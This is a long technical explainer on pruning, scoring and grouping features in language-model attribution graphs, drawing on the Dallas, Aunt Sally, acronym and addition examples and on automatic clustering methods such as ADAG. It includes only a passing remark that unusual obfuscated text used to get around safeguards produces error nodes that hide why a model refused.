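Differences are just as large between language models. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) pruned graphs for Gemma 2 (2B) with per-layer transcoders. At a threshold of 0.7, about 585 features remained in a typical graph, more than 20 times the 27 nodes left in the acronym graph at the same threshold. At 0.4, between 40 and 80 remained. The prompts, models and transcoders all differ, so it's hard to say how much each contributes. The per-layer transcoders probably raise the number, since they repeat concepts from layer to layer.

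Getting around 50 nodes takes a threshold of 0.8 for the acronym in the 18-layer model and about 0.4 for the Dallas prompt in Gemma, where Patel and colleagues were left with 42 features. The threshold alone therefore gives very little idea of how detailed a graph is. The number of nodes and the two scores are more informative.

### Twenty-one features or 458

People usually narrow the graph much further by hand after automatic pruning. Patel and colleagues looked at 15 Gemma graphs in which human annotators had put an average of 34 features per graph into groups, about 6% of the roughly 585 that remain at a threshold of 0.7. *DifFRACT* reports inspecting 50 to 100 of the roughly 400 nodes left in each graph after pruning.

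Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score the small diagrams they published because these leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting. In an addition problem, for example, features that mark the text as a maths problem matter to the answer but don't explain how the model adds. A low score for such a diagram may only mean that its author left out what readers would take for granted. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing related prompts and dropping the features that are active on all of them, which would at least make the omission systematic.

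Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, scored a hand-picked selection of features and compared it with the output of an automatic method, which sorts features by how they respond to a few related prompts. The hand-picked selection is a graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", featured on Neuronpedia, a website where people build and annotate attribution graphs. Their pruned graph had 1,182 features, of which the automatic method kept 458.

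| Selection for the Dallas prompt | Features | Groups | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked by people | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Picked by the automatic method | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an informal account of the project, gives 0.83 and 0.53 as averages over two capital-city graphs, so the figures for Dallas alone may differ slightly.

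The automatic selection has 22 times as many features and scores 0.13 higher on completeness and 0.23 higher on replacement. The small selection does surprisingly well on completeness because that score measures only the inputs of nodes still in the graph, and twenty-one features that mostly feed one another can explain most of each other's input. Its replacement score is much lower because a single missing link breaks a path from the prompt to the answer, and a selection this small lacks many links. A reader of the small graph can clearly see what drives "Austin" in the last step or two, but can trace less than a third of the output back to the words of the prompt.

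Both scores measure which features were kept, regardless of how they are grouped. Shuffling the 458 features at random among the eight boxes, so that "Texas" contained features for "capital" and "Dallas", would leave both scores unchanged. A diagram with a completeness of 0.83 can therefore still have meaningless boxes. Checking whether a label fits also takes far longer in the higher-scoring diagram, because its automatic boxes hold an average of 57 features, against four in the hand-made ones.

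A higher score does not necessarily make a selection more useful for changing the model's behaviour. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for each state, and amplified the features selected for Dallas to see whether the model would answer "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic selection and 38 with the hand-picked one. Randomly chosen features never worked. These counts are generous to both selections, because a state counted as a success if any combination of the city, state and capital features produced "Austin". The automatic method also chose the features to suppress in every case, since no human annotations exist for the other states. Even so, the 21 features seem to include most of what matters for this test, and the additional 437 mainly improve coverage.

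### Does the step that matters survive?

Most readers of the Dallas graph want to know whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step to reach Austin. The scores don't measure this. In the small graph, "Texas" has so much influence that losing it would clearly change the scores, but in a real graph the same step may be spread over many weak features or hardly affect the total.

To test this, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the intermediate place and half with a country, and pruned the graphs at 0.4. Their software, which uses a language model to group features by their descriptions, found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of the graphs. The researchers inspected the other three by hand. Two contained a suitable feature that the software hadn't grouped, and the third had no feature for the intermediate place after pruning.

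The intermediate place was still there in 99 of 100 graphs, at a threshold that leaves only 40 to 80 features. For this kind of question, a reader can prune far below the default with little risk of losing that step. Pruning may not have caused the one failure, because the feature could have been missing from the full graph too, either because the transcoder failed to capture it or because the model answered without that step.

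This result has limited reach because it covers only whether a feature is present, and a feature can remain in the graph when the path through it is broken. A graph could keep a "Texas" feature next to the output and still lose the connection from "Dallas". Ameisen and colleagues use the term chain-breaking for cases where one missing feature stops a reader from tracing a path any further back. Per-layer transcoders, which Patel and colleagues used, are more prone to this because their paths have more links. In the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, for instance, losing any intermediate link would cut the path.

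Capital-city questions are also an easy case. The intermediate place is a distinct concept with a name, and the answer usually depends heavily on it, so its features rank near the top. Features as weak as the ones for red in the image generator would have been among the first removed. A threshold that keeps "Texas" may still remove a small or unexpected influence, so someone looking for one would do better to search the full list of active features before pruning.

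## What is missing at every threshold?

Raising both thresholds to 1 restores every node and edge that pruning removed, but some of the computation was never in the graph. The graph doesn't show why attention went where it did or what produced the error terms. It also omits inactive features. If it was built with a cross-layer transcoder, it may show one step where the model took several.

Only the error terms lower the completeness score, so a graph could score a perfect 1 and still leave out the step that determined the answer.

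### What moved, but not why

At each position, a head in an attention layer computes how much to take from every earlier position (its attention pattern), then copies over some of the information there. An attribution graph covers only the copying. Because the local replacement model freezes the attention patterns, the graph's edges are exact, but they leave out any effect a feature has on the patterns themselves, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes circuit tracing with frozen patterns.

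Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges show that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why it produced that word rather than another earlier one. In small models the explanation is induction, in which a head attends to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current word. The graph leaves out the match between the two "Aunt" tokens, which is the whole mechanism.

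The same thing happens when the model has to choose the year the Second World War ended from the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. According to the graph, the model answers "B" because of a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right.

Other omissions are harder to notice than the ones in these two graphs. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention. If so, its low score is misleading, and pruning will tend to delete a word that the answer depends on.

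### Explaining the attention scores

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention patterns. A head first computes a score for each pair of positions:

score = x(q) · W · x(k)

Here x(q) is the residual stream at the position that receives the information (the query side), x(k) is the residual stream at the position that supplies it (the key side), and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Each residual stream is roughly a sum of features, so multiplying out the formula gives one term for every pair of features, plus terms for errors and constants:

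term = a(i) × a(j) × w(i, j)

In an invented example, a feature on the second "Aunt" has activation 2, a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" has activation 3, and the weight between them is 0.5, so this pair adds 3 to the score. Sorting the pairs by how much they add shows which ones made the head attend to "Sally". The researchers also record how much each head contributes to each edge, so readers know which heads to examine.

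On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had supplied the aunt-or-uncle information by copying "Aunt" onto the token after it. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of a group of heads, roughly 3–10% of the total. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

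For the question about the war, the important attention heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening these features on option B and adding them to A or C shifted the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues could only guess at this mechanism from the original graph.

Knowing which head carried an edge can matter as much as knowing which features it connects. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features on the word "banana" contributed to the answer in both cases, but no difference between them explained why the answers differed. The difference was in the heads, with one set carrying the information when the colour fitted the fruit and another when it didn't. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these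 heads changed the "Yes" to a "No".

Information can travel between two distant layers by many routes. With ten heads per layer, there are eleven options at each layer (one of the heads, or straight along the residual stream), so three layers allow 1,331 combinations. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, which places features at every layer so that each edge crosses only one. But the edges through MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may describe only the exact prompt studied.

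There are also many more items to read: if 235 features are active at each of two positions, a single head has 55,225 feature pairs to rank. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a head's scores more compactly by finding a few interpretable components within them and calculating how much each one contributes.

Even a full explanation of one score doesn't explain the attention pattern, because positions compete for attention. The head converts its scores into shares that add up to 1 with a softmax. If two tokens score 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 3, the first token's share drops to 50%, although its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for the competing positions, but someone has to check them by hand to find the ones that mattered.

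A label based on one prompt may also be too narrow. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for browsing attention heads, to study how the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions behaves on a broad range of text. Among the examples with the strongest response, they saw no multiple-choice questions. The head also picked out relevant content in a sentiment classification task and in a dialogue, using different features each time. Their best guess is that it has one general function, helping the model repeat content already marked as relevant, but they aren't fully convinced. The label "correct answer" head is accurate for the question about the war but a poor guide to what the head does elsewhere.

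Researchers can also infer a slightly wrong rule from feature pairs. Another head in the same study links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Judging from the pairs, it appeared to do so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Putting attention into the graph

A complete replacement model replaces the attention layers as well as the MLPs, instead of adding explanations to existing edges. The OpenMOSS research team announced this approach in February 2026 in the documentation of its software library, *Llamascopium*. The approach combines transcoders with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a trained substitute for an attention layer. Lorsa has many small heads, each of which writes in a single direction, and only a few are active at a time. Attention can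 then have its own nodes in the graph, as the MLPs do.

Neuronpedia added these graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B in April 2026, with the Dallas prompt as an example. Attention features appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). Selecting a triangle lists the features, and the pairs of features, that contributed most to where it attended, which is close to the information missing from the Aunt Sally graph.

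"Complete" refers to the layers covered and doesn't mean that the copy is perfect. Kamath and colleagues tried two other ways of adding attention features to transcoder graphs and found that errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. Neither was Lorsa, which may do better. Luger and colleagues raise the concern that, because each Lorsa feature writes in only one direction, a general operation such as copying an earlier word gets split across many features, when it might be easier to understand as one. The part that determines where to attend also remains complex and hard to interpret.

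*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does not use a replacement model. Its method, ACC++, starts with the components that directly affect the output. For each attention head among them, it splits the matrix W into separate channels and finds what earlier components wrote into each channel. It then removes these contributions, most important first, until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become edges in the graph, and the method repeats the process for the heads they came from.

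The resulting graphs are small, averaging 87 nodes and 215 edges for Gemma 2 (2B) on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people received something. However, the nodes are whole heads and MLPs, which are harder to name than features. A language model described the edges instead, and 31% of its descriptions for Gemma passed a statistical test of whether they fitted better than chance, compared with 63% for the older and smaller GPT-2 Small.

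Using ACC++ on the Dallas prompt, Franco and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at the last token, which causes a head in layer 18 to attend to "Dallas" and bring back "Austin". An ordinary attribution graph can't explain why the head attended there, because it takes attention as given. Their account of the trace doesn't mention Texas, possibly because ACC++, unlike an attribution graph, doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write its signal. A lookup inside an MLP would therefore stay hidden.

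### Error nodes are dead ends

A reader can trace back through a feature because the transcoder's encoder specifies how to compute it from the residual stream. An error term has no encoder, so the graph can show what it affected but not what caused it. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains that every layer with a transcoder has an error node at every token position. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so a ten-token prompt produces 170 error nodes.

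Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refuses a harmful request disguised with scrambled spelling and erratic capital letters. Features related to refusal are active just before the response begins, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so it is impossible to trace what in the request triggered the refusal. The errors probably arise because the text is so unlike the transcoder's usual input. This gap is a problem for safety research because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text on purpose.

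Error nodes can also block an explanation of an ordinary prompt. Kamath and colleagues found the "correct answer" features for the question about the war and traced them back to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

Better transcoders reduce the problem slowly. *Cross-Layer TopK* introduces a training method that lets the number of active features vary between layers. Over 100 prompts, the method raised the average replacement score by 0.04 and average completeness by 0.008 compared with a per-layer version that also used 360 features per token.

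Using all the model's own neurons would remove these errors, but the graph would be very large. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) keeps only some of the neurons in each layer and trains corrections to make up for the rest. One correction is a direct connection from the layer's input to its output, which can bring the output closer to the original. But part of the output then comes from this connection and not from any neuron a reader could examine.

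### Features that stayed off

A feature with an activation of zero has no outgoing edges, so the graph leaves it out. Yet the model's answer can depend on that feature being off.

Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature normally gets an input of 4 and a familiar name contributes −6. The total is −2, so the feature stays off and the model answers. Without the name's contribution, the feature would be active and the model might decline to answer. The graph contains neither the "can't answer" feature nor the negative edge into it, but someone who wants to know why the model made up an answer would need to see both.

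The missing feature here is the one that was suppressed. By contrast, Llama's graph for the Dallas question could include the "not southern capitals" group because that group was active and suppressed something else.

Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters, but it is hard to find among the millions of features that are inactive. The most practical solution so far is to compare two similar prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used pairs in which one prompt had a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, and the other had an unfamiliar one, "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active on at least one prompt. The "can't answer" features are active for the unfamiliar name, so researchers know what to look for in the graph for the familiar one.

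The drawback is that someone has to think of the right comparison. Comparing a prompt that has a known name with one that has an unknown name reveals features that respond to familiarity, but it may miss a feature that was off in both prompts. Attribution graphs are attractive partly because they can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for, and some of that advantage is lost with this method. Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active features and looking for inactive ones that become active as a result, which would need less guesswork but many more experiments.

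Looking at the transcoder's weights across all prompts doesn't easily solve the problem either. Many pairs of features have a large weight between them but are never active together, so the connection has no effect in practice. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues adjust each weight by how strongly the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = weight × average of (a(i) × a(j)) ÷ average of a(j)

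If feature i always switches feature j off, one of the two activations is zero on every prompt, so their product and the adjusted weight are also zero. The filter therefore removes the strongest cases of suppression along with the meaningless connections.

### Several steps folded into one

A further problem with cross-layer transcoders is that they merge steps by letting one feature write to many layers. Many of the merged steps may be mere repetition. But on the Copenhagen prompt, the merging also removed the mutual reinforcement between the Copenhagen and Denmark features, which could be a real part of how the model works.

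The training penalty encourages this. For each active feature, the transcoder pays

penalty = λ × tanh(c × decoder size × activation)

where λ and c are constants and the decoder size covers all the layers to which the feature writes. The tanh function levels off at 1, so no feature ever costs more than λ. A chain of seven strongly active features costs nearly 7λ. A single feature that writes the same seven outputs costs at most λ, so training favours the single feature whenever it can reproduce the outputs well enough.

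*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the effect in a toy model that computes simple logical functions, where the researchers knew the true circuit. The cross-layer transcoder could replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits. Its outputs matched the model's, but it gave a wrong explanation of how the model computed them.

On the Dallas prompt, a transcoder could in principle do the same by having one early feature write "Texas" to a middle layer and "Austin" to a later one. The graph would then show a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin", even if the model always used Texas as an intermediate step. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has such an edge. It may well reflect a real shortcut, but we can't rule out from the graph alone that the transcoder created it.

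One check is to build a second graph with per-layer transcoders, whose features can't skip layers this way, though its paths will be longer and contain more error. A more direct check is to suppress the middle step in the original model. If "Austin" depends entirely on "Texas", suppressing "Texas" should remove the support for "Austin" that the graph attributes to the shortcut.

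## How do people merge features into supernodes?

After pruning, a graph still has many nodes that do nearly the same thing. The boxes in the published Dallas diagram, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", are supernodes that researchers made by grouping such nodes by hand.

### Why one concept takes up several nodes

People merge features mainly because of feature splitting, in which a transcoder divides one concept into several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve "during" prompts and found no single feature that was active on all of them. In their smallest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest, with 30 million, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt.

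A related problem is feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature would otherwise cover. The general feature might then respond to every US city except New York and Los Angeles. Anyone who wants a supernode for "US cities" has to merge the general feature with the specific ones that respond to the missing cities.

Each narrow feature may capture a real difference, such as a particular kind of sentence in which "during" comes next, but someone who wants to know why the model produced "during" rarely needs that much detail. Ameisen and colleagues expect the real solution to be a transcoder with both broad and narrow features. Other researchers have proposed sparse autoencoders with a similar design.

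Apart from splitting, features in many models also repeat because later layers have to keep amplifying early information. The numbers in the residual stream grow exponentially from layer to layer, so early information would otherwise become too small relative to the rest. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for this amplification at each layer, so their graphs need more merging.

The same feature can also appear as separate nodes on several neighbouring tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found that these copies typically have similar incoming and outgoing edges, so merging them usually loses little information.

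### Deciding what belongs together

There is no fixed rule for grouping features, so Ameisen and colleagues choose the similarity that matters for their claim about the mechanism. They sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, sometimes features with similar effects on the output, and sometimes features with similar edges. They also generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

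For example, in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the fact that the word starts with D matters for completing the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. They therefore meet the criteria for context, edges and sign. The criterion that members should promote one another can only apply to features in different layers, since no edge runs between two features in the same layer.

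The same three features might not belong together on another prompt. If the model had to work out whether "digital" referred to computers or fingers, the differences in context could decide the answer, and merging the features would hide those differences.

Some groups are much more mixed. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues made one supernode out of features for the name "Michael", a layer-1 feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and some polysemantic features. One of these is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan", but they included it because it also responds to something relevant to the prompt.

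A group like this is hard to find by measuring similarity, because its features have little in common besides their role in identifying one man. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their edges, but no automatic method produced every kind of group they needed. Later software has done better, at least on simple prompts.

### The size of an edge between two groups

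Once the groups exist, the software has to combine many small edges into one arrow. For a source group S and a target group T, Ameisen and colleagues use this formula:

edge(S→T) = sum over t in T of (frac_external(t) × sum over s in S of A′[t, s]) ÷ sum over t in T of frac_external(t)

The natural reading is that A′[t, s] is the share of t's input that comes from s, and frac_external(t) is the share that comes from outside t's own group. The formula adds up what each target feature gets from the source group, then averages these totals over the target features, giving more weight to those that get a larger share of their input from outside.

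Suppose the target group has two features. One takes 0.5 of its input from the source group and 0.6 from outside its own group in total. The other takes 0.6 from the source group and gets all its input, 1.0, from outside. The merged edge is

(0.6 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 + 1.0) = 0.9 ÷ 1.6 = 0.56

A plain average would give 0.55, so the weighting hardly matters here. It matters much more when one member of a group mostly repeats another. Suppose an early "Texas" feature takes 0.8 of its input from "Dallas" and 0.2 from an error node, while a later "Texas" feature takes 0.9 from the early one and only 0.1 from "Dallas". A plain average would put the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" at 0.45, as if Dallas supplied less than half of what activates the group. The later feature gets only 0.1 of its input from outside, so the formula nearly ignores it:

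(1.0 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (1.0 + 0.1) = 0.81 ÷ 1.1 = 0.74

This is a better description, because the later feature is mostly passing on what the early one got from "Dallas".

A merged edge can understate the source's share of the group's outside input. In the first example, the two features take a total of 1.6 from outside, and 1.1 of that, or 69%, comes from the source group, but the merged edge is only 0.56. The edge is lower because the formula measures each feature's input from the source against all of that feature's input, including the part from its own group. For the same reason, the arrows into a merged box can add up to less than 1 (0.85 in this example) even when nothing is missing from the graph.

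The size of an arrow also depends on how many features each group contains. The formula sums over source features but averages over target features. Adding a feature with positive edges to the source group therefore always makes the arrow larger, while adding a feature to the target group can make it smaller. In the acronym graph, the group for saying a word with D in the right place has six features and the matching group for A has one. A difference between their arrows could partly reflect how finely the transcoder split each letter into features.

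### A session on the Dallas graph

People who annotate graphs often work backward from the output, according to Patel and colleagues. On the Dallas prompt, they would start at "Austin" and look at the features with the largest edges into it.

The features closest to the output are among the easiest to label, because the tokens they promote usually make their role clear. The annotator labels several features that promote "Austin" as "say Austin", and others that promote the names of capital cities in general as "say a capital". Features near the input are also easy to label, because they respond to particular words such as "Dallas" or "capital".

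The features in between take more work to label. Text examples and promoted tokens are often not enough, so the annotator also looks at connected features. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

One feature in the middle of the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas. "Texas law" would be a fair label for the feature by itself. However, the prompt has nothing to do with law, and the feature affects the answer only because it represents Texas, so it makes sense to put it in the "Texas" group. On a question about Texas courts, the feature's legal meaning might matter, and the annotator might keep it separate.

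Another feature is harder to place because it typically becomes active just before the word "Austin", like the "say Austin" features, but makes "Austin" less likely. Lindsey and colleagues found similar features on other prompts and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, though they aren't sure. Grouping this feature with "say Austin" would fit the context in which it becomes active, but its negative effect would cancel out part of the group's support for the answer.

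After forming a few groups, the annotator can start drawing arrows between them. Lindsey and colleagues first drew the path from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin" as three boxes in a row. They then labelled more features, formed more groups and added them to the diagram.

The researchers settled the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. This order matters because someone who already knew the results could move features between groups until the diagram matched them. The results fit the groups. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

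A researcher can take one to two hours to fully annotate a graph, according to Patel and colleagues, citing Lindsey and colleagues. At that rate, 1,000 graphs would take six months to a year of full-time work, so studies that group features by hand tend to cover only a few prompts.

The time required also limits how carefully people can examine each graph. In the 15 annotated Gemma graphs that Patel and colleagues examined, people made an average of 6.6 groups. If these graphs also took one to two hours, the annotators had two to four minutes for each feature they grouped. Looking at all of the roughly 585 features in such a graph within two hours would leave 12 seconds for each. Annotators probably ignore most of the graph and concentrate on the features they notice first.

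### Groups that depend on the claim

Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes a "not-very-principled abstraction". The biggest problem is that the groups depend on what the researcher wants to show. A researcher asking whether the model used Texas as an intermediate step would merge all the features related to Texas, while one asking what kinds of knowledge about Texas it used would split them into groups such as law and geography. Both diagrams could be accurate, but a reader who saw only one might mistake its groups for natural parts of the model.

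Researchers who group features before running the interventions can't fit the groups to the experimental results. But they have already seen the graph, so they can still choose groups that make its structure look cleaner than it is.

Manual groups also make it hard to compare prompts. Two graphs may each have a supernode labelled "say during" even though the two supernodes share no features, because many of the "during" features are active on only one prompt. The shared label isn't evidence that the model used the same mechanism on both prompts, although it may have.

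Ameisen and colleagues left readers to judge whether the groups made sense, rather than scoring them. Patel and colleagues later tested the groups in the 15 Gemma graphs. They had a language model write a description of each group from the descriptions of its features. Given this description and ten feature descriptions, a language model picked the one feature that came from the group 67% of the time, compared with 22% for groups of randomly chosen features and 10% for guessing. In a second test, the language model had to find the five passages out of ten that activated a feature in the group. It scored 82%, compared with 55% for random groups and 50% for guessing.

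Human groups are therefore far from arbitrary. However, the wrong options in both tests came from features that the annotators had left out of every group, so the scores only show that a group differs from these leftovers, which is easier than showing that each feature is in the right group. A "Texas" feature wrongly put in "say Austin" might still pass, because it is more related to Austin than a leftover punctuation feature is. The tests could also underrate some good groups because they rely on text descriptions. A group whose members have similar edges but respond to different kinds of text would score badly even if it described the mechanism well.

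### Features left out on purpose

Published diagrams also leave out necessary features that their makers consider boring, such as those that make the model more likely to answer an addition problem with a number of any kind. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a large fraction of the features and edges active on a prompt are usually boring.

Leaving out boring features makes a diagram much easier to read, but a reader can't tell why a given feature is missing. The annotator may have judged it boring, overlooked it or failed to understand it, or pruning may have removed it earlier. Only the first is a deliberate decision about what matters. Whether a feature is boring also depends on the question, because someone studying how a model recognizes a maths problem would want to see features that a diagram of addition omits.

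### Wrong labels

A mislabeled feature can end up in the wrong supernode. Ameisen and colleagues were able to check their labels for addition unusually well, because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot which ones activated each feature. They found they had made many mistakes when they relied only on examples of ordinary text.

One feature is active when one of the numbers being added ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. In the text examples, it was active before numbers ending in 5, so the researchers mistakenly thought it represented any sum ending in 5. The model has other features that do represent any such sum, including 7 + 8, and they get input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. Someone who trusted the wrong label would put the "6 + 9" feature in the same supernode as the features it feeds into, and the graph would no longer show that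 step of the calculation.

The model needs features for particular combinations of numbers first, because no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Each number contributes separately to a feature's input, and the contributions add up. Together, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 give a feature the same total input as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same numbers in the same places. If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on at least one of the other two, neither of which equals 5.

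The researchers also had trouble telling apart features that respond to a number's approximate size with different degrees of precision. Some features seemed to respond to only a few numbers, but those numbers may just have been common in the text examples.

These problems are probably worse outside arithmetic, where nobody can list every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" combine features with distinct roles at different depths of the model. A diagram with one box for "harmful request" may therefore hide several steps in the computation that leads to a refusal.

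### Why imperfect labels can still be useful

Ameisen and colleagues argue that even imperfect labels let them find significant structure in the graphs. Researchers can use the labels to predict which groups should affect which others, and test these predictions by intervening in the original model. A wrong prediction is a sign of an error in the labels, the groups or the graph.

In their experiments on 36 + 59, the researchers could use the groups to predict which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to. The graph has one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and the others stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number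 ending in 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

A failed prediction can also be hard to interpret because groups differ in size. In the acronym graph, reversing the activation of the single feature in the "say A" group barely affected the answer. The effect appeared only when the researchers set the feature to −5 times its original activation. Someone who stopped after the first attempt might have concluded that the group didn't matter.

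A successful prediction can confirm that a group as a whole does roughly what its label suggests, but not that every feature in it belongs there. The experiments usually change the whole group at once and check only whether the effects go in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues also typically try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. If one of six features is in the wrong group, the other five may still produce the expected result. Finding the mistake would require changing the features one at a time, which takes more experiments and gives smaller effects.

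## Can software form the supernodes?

On simple prompts, software can now group features about as well as people do, although its groups sometimes hide the step a reader is looking for. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering in 2025, but it fell short, perhaps because no single measure captures every kind of similarity people use.

Newer methods use more information. ADAG compares what each neuron depends on and what it affects, probe prompting compares how features respond to related prompts, and a third method gives written descriptions of the features to a language model. Another proposal repeatedly merges nodes across the whole graph, which produces groups at several levels.

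### Comparing inputs and outputs

Arora and colleagues released ADAG in April 2026 for graphs of neurons. It gives each neuron an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers. The input list shows how much each token in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output list shows how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token:

input(i) = embedding of token i × rate at which the neuron's activation changes with it

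output(j) = neuron's activation × rate at which logit j changes with that activation

Neuron labels are usually based on text examples and the tokens a neuron directly promotes. This evidence can mislead when the neuron depends on distant text or acts through later layers. In a sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. The profile avoids this problem because it traces effects all the way back to the prompt and forward to the output.

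To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists, a, and of their output lists, b. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite patterns to 1 for identical ones. ADAG sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × a × b ÷ (a + b)

Suppose two neurons have similar inputs (0.9) but nearly unrelated outputs (0.1). A plain average would be 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, the output similarity b is negative and the combined similarity is zero, however alike their inputs are. This prevents a neuron that makes "Austin" less likely from being placed in the "say Austin" group, which is an easy mistake to make when reading text examples.

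ADAG averages these similarities over a set of related prompts and then applies spectral clustering. This method treats the neurons as a network in which similar neurons have strong links, and looks for a way to divide the network that cuts as few of those links as possible. It turns each neuron's links into a short list of coordinates, then uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the neurons into k groups by those coordinates. The researchers choose k by hand.

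They compared several ways of clustering the neurons from a set of questions about state capitals, with 16 groups and with 64:

| Method | Variation in group size (16 / 64 groups) | Silhouette score (16 / 64) | Opposing pairs (16 / 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, as in ADAG | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Plain average | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, without normalizing the links | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
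| K-means applied directly to the profiles | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |

Variation in group size is the standard deviation divided by the average, so a high value means there are a few huge groups and many tiny ones. The silhouette score measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group, and the best possible score is 1. Opposing pairs are pairs of neurons in the same group whose effects have opposite signs on every output token compared.

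ADAG's method puts almost no opposing pairs of neurons in the same group, whereas k-means alone puts many together. Some of this advantage is built in, because the harmonic mean gives such pairs a similarity of zero. The measure of opposition is also lenient, since two neurons with opposite signs for "Austin" but the same sign for one other token don't count as opposing. The groups are also not well separated. Even at 64 groups, the silhouette score is only 0.19, so many neurons would fit almost as well in a neighbouring group.

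### Labels from ADAG

ADAG also labels its groups by writing a description of each group's average profile. A separate step then predicts the numbers in the profile from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers.

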